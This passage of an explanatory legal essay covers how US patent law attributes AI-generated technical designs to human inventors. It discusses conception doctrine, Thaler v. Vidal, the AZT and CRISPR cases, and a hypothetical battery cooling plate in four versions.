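# Human Conception and the Legal Attribution of AI-Generated Technical Designs

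## What does it mean to attribute a technical design to someone?

Attributing a technical design to someone means legally linking the design to that person. The most familiar example is naming an inventor on a patent. In the United States, only a natural person (a human being, not a company, state or machine) can be an inventor. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, applied this rule to an AI system in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Which human counts as the inventor depends on conception, which roughly means forming the complete idea of the working invention in one's mind. Judges developed this test when only people came up with ideas for machines. AI systems now help produce designs ranging from drugs to food containers, sometimes with very little human direction, so a company can have a useful design but no obvious person who had the idea.

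Whether such a design then lacks any legal attribution depends on what the attribution is for. People may want to know who deserves credit for a design, who owns it, or who must answer for it when it fails. These are different parties more often than one might expect, and this was true long before AI.

### What a patent covers

A patent is a right to stop other people from doing something. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), the agency that examines applications and grants patents, stresses this in its introduction for newcomers: the owner may exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention, but gains no right to make or sell it. The right holds only within the US and its territories. For a utility patent, the ordinary kind, it lasts up to 20 years from the filing date. (A "design patent", confusingly, protects the ornamental look of an article, for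 15 years from grant. A technical design, such as the layout of coolant channels in a metal plate, is a matter for a utility patent.)

To qualify for a patent, an invention has to work, be new, and not be an obvious change to something that already existed. The application must also explain how to make and use it. Training slides from the USPTO (2022) describe a patent as a quid pro quo in which the applicant gives the public this full disclosure in return for a limited period of exclusivity.

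A patent consists mostly of description and drawings, but its claims define what it covers. Each claim is a numbered sentence at the end of the document, and each feature it requires is called a limitation. Adding limitations narrows a claim, because a rival's product normally must have all of them to be covered. Under section 112 of the patent statute, reproduced by FindLaw, a claim may also depend on an earlier one. It then includes all of the earlier claim's limitations and adds a further one.

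Real claims are ugly to read, but one is worth a look, because inventorship turns on this kind of text. The Federal Circuit's *Ethicon, Inc. v. United States Surgical Corporation* (1998) concerned a trocar, the bladed instrument with which a surgeon punctures the wall of the abdomen to let in cameras and tools. Its claim 33 requires, in paraphrase:

- a shaft inside an outer sleeve, with a sharp blade at the tip and an opening along one side of the blade;
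- a blunt rod that slides through that opening;
- something, such as a spring, that pushes the rod out past the blade but lets it recede under pressure;
- a mechanism that signals to the surgeon whether the rod is in or out.

The patent named one inventor, a physician called InBae Yoon. Young Jae Choi, an electronics technician who had worked with Yoon without pay for about eighteen months, said some of the ideas were his. The court worked out what Choi had contributed, then looked for it in the words of the claim. Yoon had the idea of a blunt safety rod, but Choi had the ideas of running it through an opening in the blade and of including a signal, both of which appear in claim 33. That made Choi a joint inventor, meaning one of several people who each contributed enough to the conception of at least one claim. He had contributed to two of the patent's 55 claims.

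US courts ask who conceived the subject matter of each patent claim, rather than who invented the device as a whole, so different claims in a single patent can have different inventors.

### Inventor, applicant and owner

The statute defines the inventor as the individual who "invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention", or the individuals together if there are several. The legal scholar Aaron Fellmeth reasonably complains that this merely adds a point of obscurity. In practice, courts decide who is an inventor using the case law on conception. Someone who only paid for the research cannot be named as an inventor.

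The applicant is whoever files for the patent. This may be the inventor or a company to which the inventor has transferred, or has a duty to transfer, the invention. The owner is whoever holds title to the patent. A patent is personal property, and title passes by assignment, which must be in writing.

Ownership of an invention normally starts with the inventor, even when a company applies for the patent. This is easy to miss in a large firm, where the applicant and the owner are usually the same company and the inventors are employees named on the front page. For applications filed since September 16, 2012, the USPTO also presumes that the original applicant is the owner, according to *Ownership/Assignability of Patents and Applications* (2024), a chapter of its examiners' manual.

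In *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011), a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court, ownership of an invention depended on the wording of two agreements. Mark Holodniy, a research fellow at Stanford, signed an agreement with the university in which he "agree[d] to assign" his inventions to it. Stanford then sent him to a small company, Cetus, to learn a technique for copying DNA. Cetus made him sign a visitor's form under which he "do[es] hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he invented as a result of his access. At Cetus he helped to devise a way of measuring HIV in blood. Stanford patented the method and later sued Roche, which had bought the relevant part of Cetus. The Federal Circuit read the Stanford agreement as a promise to transfer rights later and the Cetus form as an immediate transfer. Roche therefore co-owned the invention, and Stanford's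 suit could not proceed.

Stanford replied that federal money had paid for some of the work, and that the Bayh-Dole Act, the 1980 statute on federally funded inventions, automatically gave the university title. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, without reviewing how the two contracts had been interpreted. Chief Justice Roberts granted that employers usually own what their employees produce, and that an autoworker does not own the cars he builds, but wrote that patent law "has always been different". An employer gets an employee's invention because the employee assigns it, and anyone else's interest "must trace back to the inventor".

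The exceptions to this starting point show that it is a choice. Congress has given the government direct title to inventions made under certain atomic energy, NASA and Department of Energy contracts, and an executive order ordinarily does the same for inventions by the government's own researchers. Justice Breyer, dissenting, pointed to rules like these and asked why the public should pay twice for the same invention. But these rules reassign inventions that a human made, and they were not written for inventions without a human inventor.

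### Credit, ownership and responsibility

In *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. EDO Corp.* (1993), a dispute over technology from an aircraft wing project, the Federal Circuit called it "elementary that inventorship and ownership are separate issues". A trial court had thrown out a USPTO ruling on which of two men invented first, because one company's contracts seemed to give it the technology. The appeals court reversed because who owns an invention has no bearing on who made it. It added that a company that owns an invention may not file for a patent in the name of an employee who did not invent it.

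A person can also be an inventor without owning or controlling the invention. Alexander Shukh, a semiconductor physicist, worked for the disk-drive maker Seagate from 1997 to 2009, and his employment contract assigned all his inventions to the company in advance. He also had no say in what happened to them, because employees submitted disclosure forms and an internal board chose whether to seek a patent or keep the invention as a trade secret. Seagate's patents named Shukh as an inventor 17 times. He sued over six more patents and four pending applications, claiming that the company had wrongly left him off them.

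Shukh was seeking only credit as an inventor, since winning would have brought him no share in the patents. In an October 2015 opinion, reprinted in the papers in *Shukh v. Seagate Technology* (2016), the Federal Circuit ruled that he might still have grounds to sue, because a court can remedy harm to an inventor's reputation if that harm is concrete enough. The judges noted that being an inventor is a mark of success comparable to writing an important scientific paper, and Shukh had evidence that leaving his name off the patents had hurt his chances of finding work. The court sent the case back for trial on whether his reputation had suffered, without deciding whether he had invented anything.

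Credit and ownership are separate, but the trocar case shows how much one can affect the other. Once Choi counted as a joint inventor of two claims, he presumptively co-owned the whole patent, including the 53 claims to which he had contributed nothing. He had already licensed his rights to U.S. Surgical, the company that Yoon's licensee was suing, for $300,000 and the prospect of up to $100,000 a year for ten years. All co-owners must ordinarily join an infringement suit, and Choi would not, so the suit failed. Judge Newman dissented on this point, arguing that a rule about who is named on a patent should not give anyone ownership of other people's claims. Her position has some appeal, but the majority's is the law, and it is one reason companies fight over inventorship even when nobody involved cares much about the credit.

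Responsibility is a different sort of link, a duty to answer for a design's errors and the harm it does, and it need not fall on whoever had the idea. A patent does not settle who is responsible. According to the same USPTO manual, a patent owner may be unable to sell the invention, for instance because the Food and Drug Administration has not approved it or because someone else holds a broader patent that covers it. Permission to market a product comes from other bodies of law, as do the duties of those who market it.

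A university researcher might invent a valve and assign the patent to the university, which licenses it to a manufacturer, which sells valves to a hospital. The researcher is credited as the inventor, and the university owns the patent. If a valve sticks, the hospital will probably complain first to the manufacturer, which neither invented the valve nor owns the patent. If a firm instead keeps a design secret and sells products based on it, there is no patent and no inventor of record, but the firm still controls the design in practice and customers can still complain to it.

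### AI-assisted and AI-generated inventions

The phrase "AI-assisted invention" has no settled meaning. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) applies it to any invention in which someone used AI in the inventive process, which covers everything from a routine simulation to a system that worked more or less alone. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) uses the phrase in its title but does not define it. The office treats AI systems as instruments, comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database, used by a human who conceived the invention. This description does not supply a name for inventions that no human conceived.

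Two narrower terms are more useful. An AI-assisted invention is one made with AI in which a human conceived every claim. An AI-generated invention has at least one claim that no human conceived in the legal sense.

The terms "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated" classify inventions by the outcome of a legal test, not by how much work the machine did. An invention could be AI-assisted even if an AI system did nearly all the work, or AI-generated even if an engineer spent a year on it. Because a single claim is enough to make an invention AI-generated, an applicant can make it AI-assisted by deleting that claim, without changing the product.

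### A cooling plate in four versions

Suppose that a company makes battery packs for electric cars. A metal plate sits against the cells, and liquid coolant runs through channels in the plate and carries off heat. The company files a patent application on a new plate, with two claims (a real application would give the number and name the material):

1. A cooling plate for a battery, with channels that branch, in which the channels narrow at each branching by a stated ratio.
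2. The cooling plate of claim 1, with a coating of a stated material.

Claim 1 has three limitations that matter: the battery plate, the branching channels and the ratio. Claim 2 adds the coating. The company's engineer chose the coating, but the channels and the ratio could have originated in several ways.

- **Version A.** The engineer sketched the branching channels and worked out the ratio. An AI system only checked that the coolant would flow as intended.
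- **Version B.** The engineer drew no channels. Instead the engineer wrote constraints on the plate, such as its thickness, the pressure available and the hottest temperature allowed at any point, so tight that few solutions remained. An AI system found one, with the branching layout and the ratio.
- **Version C.** The engineer stated only the goal, a plate that keeps the cells evenly cool. An AI system returned three designs. The engineer chose one and could explain why it was the best of them.
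- **Version D.** An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks on its own, picked the problem, designed the plate and tested it. The engineer's coating came from a standing instruction for all metal parts that carry coolant. Nobody studied the result before the company filed.

In every version the engineer's coating accounts for just one limitation of claim 2. Someone, or something, still has to account for the rest.

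The differences between the versions hardly matter to a driver whose battery overheats because the channels clog, since the plate and the damage are the same in each. They matter a good deal for the engineer's reputation, and they affect whether the company owns a valid patent.

They are also hard to detect from the application, because the claims, drawings and description could be identical in all four versions. Shchetynin and colleagues point out that most countries do not require applicants to disclose how an invention came about. The USPTO generally presumes that the inventors named in an application are the true inventors. If the company names the engineer, an examiner who reads version D may be unable to distinguish it from version A.

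## Why can an AI system not be named as an inventor in the United States?

If a company with a version D cooling plate candidly named its AI agent as the inventor, its patent application would fail, because the courts have read "individual", the Patent Act's word for an inventor, to mean a human being. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this with two patent applications in July 2019 and lost after nearly four years.

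### Thaler's two applications

Thaler builds AI systems that he says generate patentable inventions. He named one of them, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a "Neural Flame" (a beacon that flashes in a particular way to attract attention) and a "Fractal Container" (a drinks container based on fractal geometry). On the application form, he entered "DABUS" as the inventor's given name and "Invention generated by artificial intelligence" as the family name.

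Thaler was unusually insistent that he had invented nothing himself. He told the USPTO that he had not created DABUS to solve any particular problem, that it had only general training in the field, and that the machine, rather than a person, had recognized what was new and important in the result. He also said that he had not contributed to the conception of either invention, and that anyone skilled in the field could have taken the output and reduced it to practice (roughly, made it work). These statements rule out most of the ways a human could have claimed to be the inventor, and Thaler presumably intended that.

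An inventor must normally sign an oath or declaration, so Thaler signed a substitute statement for DABUS on the ground that it was "under legal incapacity". He also filed a document transferring DABUS's rights to himself, which he signed once for each side, and acknowledged as the machine's representative that the payment was sufficient. Yet he accepted that an AI system cannot own property. The USPTO's *Decision on Petition* (2020) notes in a footnote that this called the transfer into question. That doubt is reasonable because someone who is assigned an invention gets only the rights the inventor had, so even a ruling that DABUS was the inventor might have left Thaler without a clear title.

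The USPTO treated both applications as incomplete and asked for the inventor's legal name. Thaler objected twice, and the office issued its final refusal in April 2020. It relied on the wording of the statute and on how courts had described conception. They had called it a "mental act" and the formation of an idea "in the mind of the inventor", and the office concluded that only a natural person could perform it.

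Thaler objected that this reasoning would force applicants to name a human who had not invented anything. The office replied that naming such a person would also conflict with the statute. On Thaler's account of the facts, then, he had nobody to name, but the office expressly made no finding about who or what had created the inventions.

Thaler sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the USPTO in *Thaler v. Hirshfeld* (2021). A three-judge panel of the Federal Circuit unanimously affirmed in August 2022. After the Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case, Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2023. The government did not file a response, and the Court denied the petition on April 24. The denial left the Federal Circuit's decision as the law for patent cases nationwide, though it was not a ruling on the merits.

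### How the court read "individual"

Most of Judge Stark's short opinion for the Federal Circuit concerns the word "individual" in the Patent Act's definition of an inventor, section 100(f) of Title 35 of the U.S. Code. Congress added this definition in 2011 and used the same noun for joint inventors in the next subsection, but never defined the word.

To define "individual", the judges relied on *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), in which the Supreme Court had interpreted the word in a statute on torture. As a noun, "individual" ordinarily means a human being. The Dictionary Act, which sets default definitions for federal statutes, supports this reading. It defines "person" and "whoever" to cover companies and partnerships "as well as individuals", so an individual must be something different from those artificial entities. The Supreme Court concluded that "individual" in a federal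 statute refers to human beings unless there is some indication that Congress intended otherwise.

That rule decides most of the case, because it required Thaler to point to a positive sign that Congress wanted "individual" to cover more than it usually does. His best textual point was that nobody had AI-generated inventions in mind when writing the Act's references to individuals, so the wording could hardly be a decision to exclude them, but this did not supply the sign he needed. When he demanded evidence that Congress had meant to prohibit patents on AI-generated inventions, the district court told him that he had the burden "exactly backwards". The USPTO added that AI already existed when Congress wrote the definition in 2011, though that does not show that anyone in Congress had considered AI as a possible inventor.

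The Federal Circuit found evidence elsewhere in the Act that Congress meant inventors to be human. Section 115 of the U.S. Code's patent title requires an inventor to declare that "such individual believes himself or herself to be the original inventor". The judges reasoned that Congress would have added "itself" if it had wanted to allow non-human inventors. They declined to decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, noting that nothing in the record showed that one can and that Thaler had signed the declaration on DABUS's behalf.

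The exception that Thaler used does not help him much either. An applicant may file a substitute statement if an individual has died, is under legal incapacity, cannot be found, or has a duty to assign the invention but refuses to sign. In every case, the statement must stand in for one by an individual. The declaration must also acknowledge that a willful falsehood can bring a fine or up to five years in prison. The court did not rely on this requirement, but it is hard to see how such a warning could apply to software.

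Finally, the court looked to its own precedents. In *Beech Aircraft*, it had written that "only natural persons can be 'inventors'". In *University of Utah v. Max-Planck* (2013), a state university's suit to correct a patent's inventorship, it had excluded both corporations and states. The court said its reasoning in these cases had not depended on the institutions being collective entities, so the precedents were also relevant to a single machine.

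The reasoning in *Max-Planck* depended on the idea that only humans are capable of conception. The original sentence opened with the words "to perform this mental act", meaning conception, and said that inventors must be natural persons to do so. The USPTO had pressed the same argument in 2020. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, the Federal Circuit quoted the sentence without its opening words and reached its result without relying on that argument.

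### Thaler's counterarguments

Thaler first pointed to other parts of the Act that use a broader word. Section 101, which lists what can be patented, begins "Whoever invents or discovers", and section 271 uses "whoever" for those who infringe patents, who are often companies. He argued that if "whoever" includes non-humans, "inventor" might too. The Federal Circuit replied that patents under section 101 are subject to the Act's other conditions, including the definition of an inventor. A company's ability to infringe a patent does not show whether it can invent something. USPTO officials had argued in 2020 that "whoever" suggests a natural person, but the Dictionary Act shows that the word is broader. The judges noted this error in a footnote and instead accepted the office's argument based on the word "individual".

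Thaler next relied on section 103, the obviousness provision, under which patentability does not depend on "the manner in which the invention was made". He reasoned that if a person and an AI system independently arrived at the same beacon, and only the person's could be patented, patentability would depend on how the invention was made. The court answered that Congress included this language to make clear that an inventor needs no "flash of creative genius", so a result reached by routine testing can still be nonobvious. It concluded that a provision on how people invent does not override one on who may be an inventor.

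This seems to be the right reading of the statute, but Thaler was also right about its effect. The plates in versions A and D are identical, so any difference in whether the company can patent them comes from how they were designed. The USPTO had acknowledged this in its 2020 decision, describing inventorship as a long-standing condition for getting a patent.

Thaler also made policy arguments in the district court. He argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would make it more worthwhile to build AI capable of inventing, and would encourage owners to disclose and sell the results. He also argued that allowing an AI to be named would protect human inventors, because people who must name a human may be tempted to take credit for work they did not do. In his view, omitting DABUS would not be unfair to it, since it has no interest in being acknowledged, but false credit would devalue the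 credit that human inventors earn.

Neither court spent long on whether Thaler's policy arguments were correct. The district judge held that they could not override the plain meaning of the statute and were a matter for Congress. The Federal Circuit called them speculative, with no basis in the Act or in the record. Thaler also appealed to the Constitution, which allows Congress to grant patents "to promote the progress of science and useful arts". The judges replied that the clause gives Congress a power, which it used by passing the Patent Act, and that Thaler had not argued that a human-only rule was unconstitutional. The litigation did not answer the empirical question of whether the rule discourages anyone from inventing or disclosing. The worry that applicants will name false inventors is harder to dismiss as speculation, because the USPTO normally presumes that the named inventors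 are the true ones.

Thaler also cited South Africa, which had granted patents with DABUS as the inventor. The Federal Circuit said this did not alter its conclusion because the South African office had not been interpreting the American statute.

### What the case did not decide

The Federal Circuit set aside what it called "metaphysical matters", such as the nature of invention and the rights, if any, of AI systems. It did not consider whether a machine can conceive an invention or whether DABUS had done so. The USPTO did not challenge Thaler's account for the purposes of the lawsuit, and the judges relied on the undisputed record. The decision is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that DABUS conceived an invention.

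The district judge had gone slightly further, writing that AI might one day satisfy accepted meanings of inventorship but "that time has not yet arrived". Neither side had gathered evidence on the question. The opinion cited a USPTO report from October 2020, which found that most public commenters thought the AI of the day could not invent without human intervention. This was an impression of the technology in 2020, and the Federal Circuit did not repeat it. Under its reasoning, the abilities of AI systems make no difference, because even a system that formed better ideas than any engineer would not be an "individual".

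The court also left open the far more common case in which a human invents something with the help of AI. Thaler had disclaimed any part in the conception, so the court was "not confronted today" with that question. The USPTO had told him in December 2019 that using a machine as a tool does not generally stop a person from being an inventor, provided that the person contributed to the conception. Its later guidance on AI develops the same idea. If Thaler had named himself, someone would have had to examine what he contributed. *Thaler v. Vidal* rules out naming the AI agent in version D, but it does not settle whether the engineer in version B or C is an inventor.

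Because the ruling rests on the wording of a statute, Congress could presumably change the result by rewriting the definition of "inventor". The court did not consider whether the Constitution, which refers to "Inventors", would limit Congress's power to do so.

Requiring a human inventor does not by itself require human conception. *Thaler v. Vidal* is about the word "individual" in section 100(f), while the conception requirement comes from how courts interpret the words "invented or discovered". A legislature could keep the requirement of a human inventor but identify that person by another test, such as who ran the AI system or who checked its output.

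### The parallel in copyright

Copyright law also requires a human, but it does not use the conception test. It protects an original work once it is "fixed" in a tangible form, such as a drawing or a recording, and a painter can be the author of a picture without first having the whole of it in mind, as conception would require. Thaler applied in 2019 to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", with an AI system called the Creativity Machine as its author, and he lost again in the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges had less statutory guidance than in the patent case. They inferred that authors must be human from provisions about an author's lifespan, heirs, signature and intentions, and from the way the Act treats machines as tools. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on March 2, 2026, but the justices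 can still take up the question in another case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026). Copyright law is also more flexible about companies. When an employee creates a work as part of the job, the employer is "considered the author" and owns the copyright from the start, whereas patent law never treats the employer as the inventor. Thaler tried to use this rule by describing the Creativity Machine as his employee, but the court rejected the argument because a human must still have created the work, even if the law then treats someone else as its author.

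## What must a person have had in mind to have conceived an invention?

*Thaler v. Vidal* settled that an inventor must be human. Courts determine which human by asking who conceived the invention. They treat inventing as having a mental part, conception, and a practical part, reduction to practice. An inventor can complete the practical part either by building the invention and finding that it works ("actual" reduction to practice) or by filing a patent application that fully describes it ("constructive" reduction to practice).

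A person can therefore invent something without building it, and building it, however skillfully, does not by itself make someone an inventor. The case usually cited for this is the Federal Circuit's *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), a dispute over AZT, the first drug approved for AIDS.

### The AZT patents

Burroughs Wellcome, a drug company, began looking for an AIDS treatment after scientists identified HIV as the cause in mid-1984. It tested compounds on two mouse viruses of the same general type as HIV, rather than on HIV itself. AZT, an existing compound, did well against both at low concentrations. In December, five of the company's scientists met to discuss patenting AZT's use against AIDS. By February 6, 1985, the company had drafted a patent application describing the compound's structure, how to prepare it as a medicine and what doses to give.

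At that point nobody at the company knew whether AZT had any effect on HIV. Two days earlier, the company had sent a sample of the drug, labeled only "Compound S", to Samuel Broder at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Broder's team had a test that used live HIV and a special line of human immune cells. His colleague Hiroaki Mitsuya ran it, and on February 20 Broder phoned to say that Compound S was active against the virus.

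Several years later two makers of generic drugs, Barr and Novopharm, sought approval to sell their own AZT, and Burroughs Wellcome sued them over six patents. Both firms argued that Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had only a hope until the NIH results came in, so the NIH scientists were joint inventors. Barr had a license from the government, which would own a share of the patents if that argument succeeded. Novopharm argued that the patents were invalid because they left inventors out.

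The Federal Circuit ruled for Burroughs Wellcome on five of the patents, which cover preparations of AZT and its use to treat people with HIV or AIDS. It defined conception as forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea is complete once it is clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. The draft application met this standard. Barr and Novopharm conceded that a skilled person could learn from it how to use the inventions, and its doses matched those that the Food and Drug Administration eventually approved.

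An inventor does not need to know that the invention will work, because finding that out is part of reduction to practice. Barr and Novopharm wanted to show that the mouse tests were bad at predicting activity against HIV. The judges held that this would have made no difference, because an inventor's confidence in an approach and reasons for choosing it are irrelevant to conception. A lucky guess can therefore be a conception if it is specific enough. A stricter rule would have courts grading the quality of an inventor's reasoning.

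The judges refused to describe the NIH scientists Broder and Mitsuya as a mere "pair of hands", and noted that very few other people could have interpreted the test results. But the test confirmed an idea that was already complete, so running it did not make them inventors. They might have been joint inventors if their experiments had helped to form the idea.

The sixth patent had a different outcome. It claims a method of using AZT to increase the number of T-lymphocytes, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Broder and another NIH scientist, Robert Yarchoan, observed this increase in the first trial on patients, and Broder told the company about it in July 1985. The company had no earlier document stating that AZT could raise the count.

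The evidence was mixed on whether the company's scientists had themselves thought that the drug could raise a patient's T-cell count. The draft application explained that HIV destroys these cells, and a draft plan for the trial called for monitoring them, so it would have been natural to expect a recovery. But Broder testified that nobody knew whether the cells could recover. An earlier drug, suramin, had shown some activity against HIV without raising the count. The Federal Circuit sent this patent back to the trial court to decide whether the company's scientists actually had the idea in mind, rather than whether a skilled person could have thought of it.

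Judge Lourie dissented on the sixth patent because he saw the rise in T-cells as an inevitable result of treating HIV with AZT. He compared the majority's approach to counting aspirin's use against pain and the way it relieves pain as two inventions. He was probably right about what the drug does. However, nobody had asked the majority to decide whether the sixth patent covered a separate invention, so they assumed that it did. On that assumption, the company's scientists needed to have conceived it separately, even though patients would be taking the same pill.

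### A particular solution

"Definite" in the test means that the idea must be specific. The Federal Circuit requires an inventor to have "a particular solution to the problem at hand", not just a general goal or a research plan. For example, finding a drug that stops HIV was a goal and testing compounds on mouse viruses was a plan for reaching it, while giving patients AZT in stated forms and doses was a solution.

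The judges contrasted this with *Smith v. Bousquet* (1940), in which rival inventors each claimed to be the first to think of using two known compounds as insecticides. Neither side knew which insects one of the compounds might kill, or how to apply it, until somebody ran successful tests. The suggestion that a chemical might be an insecticide was too vague to be a conception.

An idea is "permanent" when it has settled. If researchers keep changing their design in important ways, the design they started with was probably not the invention they ended up claiming, so courts look at what happened after the supposed conception. In the AZT case, a brief laboratory test and the usual clinical trials for a drug followed the draft, with no long period of research and modification.

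Lourie disagreed with this part of the reasoning too, although he agreed with the result on the five patents. In his view, an idea is either complete or incomplete on the day someone has it, and a later failure cannot make a complete idea incomplete. The majority could reply that later experiments are evidence of how complete the idea was. Still, Lourie identifies a real risk of hindsight. Two engineers could draw identical sketches on the same day, and a court might find that only one had conceived the invention, because the other's later experiments failed.

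The inventor must also have every limitation of the claim in mind. The USPTO asks whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations". An engineer who thinks of a battery plate with branching channels but not of the ratio by which they narrow has not conceived claim 1 of the cooling-plate application. The engineer may well have conceived a broader claim that leaves out the ratio, though that claim might fail for other reasons, such as being obvious. Joint inventors do not each need the whole idea, but together they must have conceived all of it.

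Inventors must also be able to prove when they had the idea, with evidence beyond their own word.

### When the idea comes only with success

Sometimes a person cannot form the complete idea until the experiment has worked. *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991) concerned the gene for erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. One side claimed to have conceived the invention when it devised a strategy for finding the gene, before it knew the gene's sequence, the order of its chemical units. Several companies tried and failed to find the gene. In *Fiers v. Revel* (1993), the claimed invention was DNA that codes for an interferon, a protein that helps the body resist viruses. One of the rivals also claimed to have conceived it before anyone on his side knew the sequence.

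The Federal Circuit found no conception in either case until experiments revealed the gene's sequence. To conceive a chemical substance, a person must know its structure and a workable method of making it. Knowing what a gene does, or how one might look for it, is not enough. When the structure is unknown until experiments reveal it, conception and reduction to practice happen at the same time.

Barr and Novopharm argued that the gene cases set a rule for all unpredictable fields, that nobody could conceive an invention without some experimental reason to think it would work. The Federal Circuit rejected that rule. There was no conception in the gene cases because the idea itself was incomplete. AIDS research in 1985 was unpredictable, but chemists already knew the structure of AZT and how to make it.

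### Recognizing an unexpected result

Because conception is mental, making something by accident does not count as conceiving it. *Silvestri v. Grant* (1974) was a priority contest over a new form of ampicillin, an antibiotic. The court held that an "accidental and unappreciated" duplication of an invention does not defeat the rights of someone who later becomes the first to recognize it. That person need not use the wording of the eventual patent claim, but must understand that they have made something new with the relevant features.

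The same issue arose in *Invitrogen v. Clontech* (2005), about a modified version of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The natural enzyme also breaks down the RNA it is copying, but the modified version largely does not. Researchers at Columbia University had also been working on altered forms of the enzyme, and a trial court dated their conception early enough to invalidate more than two hundred of Invitrogen's patent claims. According to Zuhn's *Invitrogen Corp. v. Clontech Laboratories* (2005), the Federal Circuit vacated that decision because the trial court had misapplied the law of appreciation, which requires researchers to understand what they have made. Having an enzyme with the right property is not enough for conception if nobody has realized that the enzyme has that property.

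Recognition therefore matters most when a result is a surprise, because it can complete a conception that the experimenter did not have when the experiment began. In these cases, the people who had to recognize the result were also running the research, so the decisions do not establish whether understanding a design from an AI system is enough for conception.

### Does the inventor have to know that it will work?

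In the AZT case, the Federal Circuit held that a person can conceive an invention without knowing that it will work. The court returned to the question in the long dispute over CRISPR-Cas9 gene editing, where the supposed inventors had many doubts and recorded many of them in emails.

CRISPR systems are natural immune defenses in bacteria. In the type at issue, RNA guides a protein called Cas9 to a particular stretch of DNA, which the protein then cuts. A group that included Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Martin Jinek (the California group) simplified the system by joining its two RNA molecules into one, and showed that it could cut DNA outside a cell. The California group and Feng Zhang of the Broad Institute, a research center in Massachusetts, disputed who invented a version that works in eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and include those of animals and plants.

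Both sides had applied under an older law that gave the patent to whoever invented first. For newer applications, priority depends on the filing date, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains in *One Battle After Another*. But conception still decides who the inventors are, so rulings from these older contests remain relevant.

Zhang had reduced the invention to practice by October 5, 2012, when he submitted his results to the journal *Science*. The California group claimed to have done so by August 9, based on a test in zebrafish embryos, but the USPTO did not accept this, and the next success the group claimed was in late October. To win, the group had to show that it had conceived the invention before Zhang's success and then worked diligently to reduce it to practice. Its main evidence was a page in Jinek's notebook from March 1, 2012, with a diagram of the joined RNA, Cas9 and a target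 labeled as DNA in a mammalian cell.

The experiments that followed went badly. In August Doudna called one result in human cells "very exciting", but a week later a repeat showed no editing. In the zebrafish test, which a collaborator ran, about one embryo in 30 lacked eyes, the expected effect of successful editing, but the group warned in its own slides that editing might not be the cause. By October Doudna was calling new results "disappointing" and wondering whether the RNA's design was to blame. In 2022 the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the USPTO tribunal that hears such disputes, ruled for Broad, relying heavily on these doubts.

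In *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc.* (2025), the Federal Circuit vacated the board's ruling on conception because the board had confused conception with reduction to practice by requiring the California group to know that its system would work. The group needed more than a "general hope", but not certainty. The court told the board to consider whether a person of ordinary skill could have made the system work from the group's idea, whether other laboratories had done so by routine methods, and whether the group had itself described routine methods and later succeeded with them. The board could still consider the group's statements of doubt, but it had to ask whether those doubts had led the group to change its original idea in substance.

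One difficulty was an earlier case, *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), in which a scientist had claimed yeast that assembles a viral protein into particles. Nobody had seen yeast do this, and he had no method for making it happen, only the hope that it would. The Federal Circuit held that this "bare hope" was not a conception. In 2025 the court distinguished that claim, which described the result of a biological process, from the CRISPR claims, which described a system that functions in eukaryotic cells. The distinction is narrow, because a system that functions in a cell presumably produces a result there.

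The judges also upheld a finding that the group's first two patent applications, from May and October 2012, did not describe the invention well enough to show that the group possessed it. In *A "Bare Hope of A Result"*, the law professor Jacob Sherkow (2025) argues that the decision contradicts itself and is in tension with conception doctrine. Adequate written description and complete conception are separate legal requirements, but it is hard to see how the group could have had only routine work left to do when its applications failed to show skilled readers that it had the invention.

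The Patent Trial and Appeal Board held that awkwardness against the California group when it ruled for Broad again in its *Decision on Priority* (2026), issued on March 26. The board noted that the Federal Circuit had called the subject "highly unpredictable and complex" in 2012, and concluded that an ordinary researcher with a PhD would have needed instructions that the group did not have.

The California group pointed to several other laboratories that had quickly made the system work after the group announced its test-tube results in June 2012. According to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Circuit CRISPR Patent Remand Ignites 'Conception' Debate* (2025), legal commentators had already disagreed about whether such successes would show that the remaining work was routine or that the laboratories were exceptionally good. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board took the second view, finding that these laboratories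 had more than ordinary capabilities and that some had lengthened the RNA to make it work in cells. The group replied that one laboratory had used the group's RNA unchanged, but the board did not consider this decisive.

The board also found that the group was still considering significant changes in October, including to the RNA. The patent claims did not specify most of the details under discussion, such as which form of the Cas9 gene to use. But they required a system that could edit DNA in a eukaryotic cell, so the board held that the inventors needed to have in mind whatever was necessary for that. When a claim requires a function, inventors may therefore need to have in mind details that the claim does not specify.

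To win on an earlier conception, the California group had to prove that it had worked diligently until it succeeded, yet the board treated seven months of diligent work as a sign that the conception was incomplete. In *The Decision on Priority*, the patent attorney Kevin Noonan (2026) criticized the board, which had decided the case without an oral hearing, and saw little sign that it had corrected the errors the Federal Circuit had identified. The group filed a notice of appeal in May 2026, according to the law firm Lerner David's *PTAB Reaffirms Broad's Priority in CRISPR-Cas9 Interference*.

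The rule that an inventor need not know the invention will work is secure for now, because the board accepted it on remand. The disagreement is about how much work can remain when an idea is complete, and in a difficult field that can decide the case.

### Ideas from other people

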